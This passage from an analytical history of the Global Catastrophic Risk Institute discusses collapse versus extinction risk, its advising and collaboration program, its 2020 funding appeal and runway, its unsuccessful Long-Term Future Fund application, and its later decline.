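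The comparison then depends on the chance of recovery. If, for illustration, survivors have a 50% chance of rebuilding, the collapse of civilization loses on average half as much of the future as extinction does. Collapse is then the larger risk if it is more than twice as probable as extinction. If the chance of rebuilding is 99%, collapse has to be more than 100 times as probable.

The authors also argued that even a successful recovery would probably delay the settlement of space. This is a weaker argument. A late start would leave civilization permanently smaller if it grew exponentially until some fixed date, but if growth stops at a ceiling, such as the number of planets within reach, a late starter catches up. The authors thought any given region of space would probably have such a ceiling.

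They concluded that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important" than large risks that leave survivors. Baum later said this was a toned-down statement that all the authors could support. He himself thought the usual emphasis on extinction was wrong, and said he had lacked the funding to develop this view.

The cautious version seems right. A single industrial revolution is very weak evidence that survivors would fail to recover, but it is no better evidence that they would almost certainly succeed, and the case for treating extinction as a separate category depends on recovery being nearly certain. The chance of recovery also affects the argument about deterrence, because the lower it is, the worse it is that nuclear weapons make wars more severe, and the more wars they have to prevent to make up for it.

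### The topics left aside

Better estimates would require research on the aftermath of catastrophe, one of the two topics that GCRI did not work on in 2019. GCRI had begun this work by 2013, when Timothy Maher and Baum's *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* called for models of how different catastrophes would affect survivors and for plans to help them adapt and recover. The BBC essay brought some of these questions to a wider public in 2019 but added no new research.

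The other was nanotechnology, in particular atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble materials atom by atom. Some scientists doubt that it is feasible. If it is, it could supply clean energy and devices that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it could also make weapons easier to mass-produce. This is another risk-risk tradeoff, even harder to quantify than asteroid deflection because nobody has built the technology.

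## The advising program, the 2020 appeal and what followed

With two full-time workers and a part-time director of research, GCRI could not cover all seven of its topics, and in 2019 it sought more people. In May it started its advising and collaboration program with an open call for anyone who wanted its advice or to work with it.

In *GCRI Call for Advisees and Collaborators*, de Neufville described the call as preliminary and informal. It was open to people at any stage of their careers. Among people with a doctorate or similar experience, GCRI wanted those already working on the social side of AI or on comparing risks, as well as those in social science, policy or risk analysis who wondered how their skills might apply. It also hoped to hear from students and junior professionals, some of whom might contribute to its projects while others would only need advice on what to study or where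 to work. People could write from anywhere, though GCRI slightly preferred the Americas for practical reasons. It could not pay collaborators, which probably made it harder for recent graduates to take part than for professors, who already had salaries.

By the end of the year, GCRI had dealt with more than 50 people, from undergraduates to senior professionals. It held 40 one-on-one advising sessions, three group sessions, five themed group calls and one in-person meeting. It made 27 private introductions, some between participants and some to other people it knew. The program's main expense was $150 for an internet phone service. GCRI called the program a great success.

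These figures show that GCRI was busy, but not whether it changed anyone's career. When a reader asked about the aims of the call, de Neufville answered that GCRI wanted to encourage talented people to make careers in the field, help build its community and get to know people. The number of sessions and introductions is a fair measure of the last aim. To measure the effect on careers, GCRI would have had to ask participants a year or two later what they were doing and whether they would have done it anyway. The second question is hard to answer, because someone who writes to a small think tank about global catastrophe is probably already looking for such work.

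One participant's account illustrates the difficulty of crediting a job to the program. GCRI's *November Newsletter* (2019) appears alongside a post by a recent graduate working on AI policy at Singapore Management University, which looks like the sort of career the program was meant to encourage. The program couldn't have led to the job, because the graduate had moved to Singapore for it in April, a month before the call went out. GCRI may still have helped, since it had been in touch with the graduate earlier, at university.

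The $150 phone bill also understates the program's cost because it leaves out staff time. If each of the 49 sessions, calls and meetings took two hours of GCRI's time, including preparation, and each introduction took half an hour, the total would be about 110 hours. GCRI spent about $250,000 in 2019 on roughly two and a half workers, or $50 per hour of work, so the time would have cost about $5,500, or $110 a person. Because 110 hours is less than three weeks of one person's work, the program can't explain much of the year's low output of papers.

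### Later rounds of the program

GCRI repeated the program every year, and the 2024 round was its sixth. The fullest accounts are GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) and *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022). Its annual reports cover the 2020 and 2024 rounds more briefly.

| Year | People GCRI spoke with | Introductions | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
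| 2019 | More than 50 | 27 | – |
| 2020 | 50 | – | – |
| 2021 | 81 | 44 | 12 |
| 2022 | 48 | 22 | 4 |
| 2024 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

Responses to the call peaked in 2021, when 96 people answered. GCRI wrote that it had spoken with more than twice as many people that year as in any previous year, which conflicts with its earlier report that it spoke with 50 people in 2020. GCRI may have counted people differently from year to year, so small differences in the table mean little, but the fall after 2021 is too large to be explained by counting alone.

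GCRI held 99 one-on-one calls with the 81 participants in 2021, so at least 63 of them had only one. A single call may be enough to help someone find the right contact or drop a bad plan, but its influence is small compared with everything else that shapes a career.

The best evidence that the program achieved something is the Fellowship, which GCRI created in 2021 to recognize people who had contributed significantly to its work. Ten of the first 12 Fellows had come through the advising program, eight of them that year. Four participants also presented research at that year's meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, which none of them had attended before. Because GCRI chose the Fellows for their work with GCRI, the Fellowship shows that the program found collaborators for GCRI. It is weaker evidence about the other participants, most of whom never worked on a GCRI project.

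GCRI had concluded from the first round that many people lacked the career support they wanted, especially in places with few people working on catastrophic risk. Baum repeated the point in a December 2019 comment on the effective altruism forum, calling work outside the usual geographic hubs "ripe for further investment". The later rounds support GCRI's conclusion only in part. People wrote from more than 24 countries in 2021, including Tahiti and Jordan, and more than 26 in 2022, including Rwanda and Nepal, but most in both years lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

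Participants in the advising program, like donors, tended to favor AI. In 2021, 39 people asked about GCRI's AI policy project and two about its project on near-Earth objects. This partly reflects what GCRI had to offer, since it supplied the list of projects and AI funding had shaped that list. In 2022 the war in Ukraine brought in people worried about nuclear weapons, although more still asked about AI.

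### The plans and appeal for 2020

GCRI planned no major change of direction for 2020. It would continue its AI work regardless of new funding, because it had projects to finish, and would run the advising program again on a scale that depended on funding. Its leads for new funding were mostly for AI and for nuclear weapons, where they concerned its analysis of nuclear war risk. GCRI repeated that it would especially like funding for comparing risks. It also wanted to manage its projects better, now that it had a more complicated mix of them, and to better balance research, outreach and publishing.

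GCRI had a budget of about $250,000 a year and enough in reserve to operate through the beginning of 2021. It asked for up to $1.5 million, as it had a year earlier, to expand and to operate for longer. It was in touch with several people who could take on work if it had the money, some of whom it had met through the advising program. But it named no posts or salaries, so donors could not tell what the first $100,000 would pay for.

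The reviewer Larks, who compares AI safety organizations each year for donors, credited GCRI with about $310,000 in cash and pledges. Dividing this by yearly spending of $250,000 gives a runway of about 1.2 years. Counted from December 2019, it ends around March 2021, which agrees with GCRI's own estimate. Larks called the calculation, which assumes constant spending, very naive. At the $500,000 a year that GCRI had hoped to spend, the same money would have lasted a little over seven months, so GCRI couldn't grow much on its reserves.

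Larks was skeptical of charities that raise money to hold much more than about 18 months of runway. By that standard, GCRI needed only another $65,000 to continue as it was. Even to spend $500,000 a year, it needed $440,000, less than a third of what it asked for. Baum objected that such a standard could bias the field against senior people, who may have families, mortgages and better-paid alternatives. He pointed out that future donations are never certain, even for someone who does excellent work.

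Baum has a point, since GCRI wanted to hire such people, and many of them would sensibly refuse a job with 15 months of funding. But this is a better reason for a donor to guarantee a particular person's salary for several years than to build up general reserves before anyone has agreed to take a job.

Larks, who had praised GCRI in earlier years for producing a remarkably large volume of research, also noted that its output had slowed somewhat despite the second full-time worker. Between 2018 and 2019, spending rose by nearly 80% while publications fell from six to five. On those numbers alone, a donor would have had reason to wonder what a further $1.5 million would produce.

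One year's output is limited evidence, however. In 2020 GCRI listed seven publications: four journal papers, a book review and two magazine essays. This gives some support to its explanation that its 2019 output was partly a matter of timing, though seven is only one more than in 2018, when its budget was about half as large.

### The exchange with the Long-Term Future Fund

Earlier in 2019, GCRI had applied unsuccessfully to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement to projects that aim to improve the long-term future. The fund received almost 100 applications for its spring round and recommended 23 of them, according to Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). GCRI is not among those 23, nor is it on the final list of 21 grants, worth $875,150, in the fund's *April 2019* (2019).

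Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's five voting members, published the feedback he had sent to GCRI. In the comments on his *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 Grant Decisions* (2019), he wrote that he had been "quite positive on this grant" and explained what would have made him very excited about it. He had read about six of GCRI's papers and was pleasantly surprised, most of all by its model of the probability of nuclear war.

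One favorable reviewer was not enough to win a grant, which fits how the fund voted. At first each member scored applications from −5 to +5, and almost every successful one had at least two fairly strong supporters. The members then tried a second method, in which each could propose grants from a share of the budget. Habryka said some members had disliked the first method because it favored grants that everyone thought vaguely good but nobody was excited about. Both methods produced nearly the same list, and an application that a member liked but didn't love could easily have missed out under either.

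Habryka's main doubt was about GCRI's intended audience. Neither he nor the other members had read its papers before the application, so he inferred that GCRI wasn't writing for them and was probably writing for policymakers. He was not enthusiastic about approaching policymakers while people who study catastrophic risk still understood so little about strategy. He also didn't think GCRI was using its papers to try to resolve the field's most basic confusions.

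Baum's reply had four parts. On audience, he said GCRI wrote for policymakers but also for effective altruists, specialists in catastrophic risk, scholars in neighboring fields and companies. The nuclear model was aimed at policymakers partly because its sponsor, the Global Challenges Foundation, had requested this. He said GCRI could have explained this in its application if it had known how much audience mattered, and he suggested that the fund let applicants answer questions during the review. This would probably have helped, though applicants should expect a funder to ask who will use their research.

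Baum observed that people in the movement who did no policy outreach were much less comfortable with it than those who did. He granted that some outreach is delicate, such as when it draws attention to a dangerous technology, but said much of it is mundane. He also distinguished outreach from policy research, which was much of what GCRI did. If nobody knows what to tell officials, that is a reason to fund research on the question. This seems a good answer to Habryka's worry about strategy, provided the research is about strategy and not about how to promote a policy the researchers have already chosen.

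The third part was about expertise. Habryka had said that policy was not his field, so Baum argued that someone else should have reviewed at least that part of the application, and recommended some form of peer review. He added that interdisciplinary proposals may do badly because reviewers tend to prefer their own subjects. Habryka agreed about interdisciplinary work, but said he had played only a partial role in the decision and that other members knew more about policy.

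Habryka recommended the grant, so his lack of expertise can't explain why it was rejected. Members who were less favorable had more influence on the decision, and the exchange doesn't include their reasons. Some of them may have shared his reservations about policy work. Three years later, weeatquince (2022) complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund advertised for policy projects but almost never funded them, and one of the fund's managers acknowledged setting a high bar for projects that involve contact with policymakers. This fits GCRI's experience but doesn't establish why the fund turned GCRI down.

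The last point, fundamental research, was the most important for GCRI because it concerned the work Baum cared about most. To show that GCRI studied basic questions, he listed three papers, including *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*. Habryka had read two of the three before making his recommendation. He thought they mostly covered familiar ideas and were harder to read than earlier writing on the subject. Unlike the nuclear model, they had not improved his understanding of the world. Another commenter had wanted a GCRI paper on nuclear war to examine the data in detail instead of giving a high-level summary.

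Baum replied that the trajectories paper was a consensus statement and that others had received it well. Larks, for one, had written that it might become the default reference on its topic. Baum also repeated his complaint that work across risks lacked funding.

GCRI's funding pattern seems to have perpetuated itself. Donors paid for detailed work on single risks, so GCRI's detailed papers were about single risks, and its work across risks consisted largely of overviews. A reviewer comparing the two would naturally prefer the single-risk papers and see little reason to fund more overviews. A detailed comparison of two risks, with probabilities estimated as carefully as those in the nuclear model, might have attracted funding for work across risks, but it would have cost more than GCRI could easily spare.

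### Money and staff after 2019

GCRI did not raise the $1.5 million in 2020. At the end of that year it had a budget of about $300,000 and enough in reserve to last through the beginning of 2022. Its money would now run out a year later than before, which implies that it raised perhaps $350,000 in 2020, a little more than it spent. This was a good result for an organization that had operated on $140,000 in 2018, but it was only enough for GCRI to continue and grow modestly, not to become the institute Baum had described.

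GCRI grew mainly by paying outside collaborators for part-time and temporary work. It had some money for this in January 2020, when it opened a new round of the advising program tied to its AI projects and advertised the junior post that McKenna Fitzgerald later filled. This arrangement suited people who could not take a full-time job, and it left GCRI with fewer commitments if donations fell. Because of that risk, GCRI chose to grow cautiously during the pandemic. Its staff already worked remotely, so the pandemic disrupted it less than many organizations. In its appeal at the end of 2020, GCRI asked for support without naming a sum.

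GCRI continued to depend heavily on Gordon Irlam. After he had funded its AI work for three years, GCRI announced that he had given another $200,000 for 2022. That would have covered two-thirds of the budget if it had stayed at its 2020 level. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, also supported GCRI in 2019 and helped pay for the 2021 advising program, though GCRI did not give the amounts when thanking it. Irlam kept giving after seeing the results, which is a point in GCRI's favor. But relying on him also left GCRI exposed to one person's decisions and kept its work on the single risk he wanted to fund.

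GCRI was shrinking by 2023, when it lost two team members. The Live Forever Club, a website that summarized GCRI's annual report, described 2023 as a year of transition. GCRI published two papers that year, one on policies that address many catastrophic risks at once and one on nuclear winter and public health. De Neufville had already left, and Barrett left his post in late 2024. Baum was then the only one remaining of the three leaders he had hoped to employ full-time.

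The latest figures for the advising program appear to be from 2024, when GCRI spoke with 23 people, fewer than half as many as in the program's first year. One of the three Fellows for 2024 was working on peace and East Asia, another on links with the insurance industry and undergraduate teaching, and the third on building up the study of catastrophic risk in Africa.
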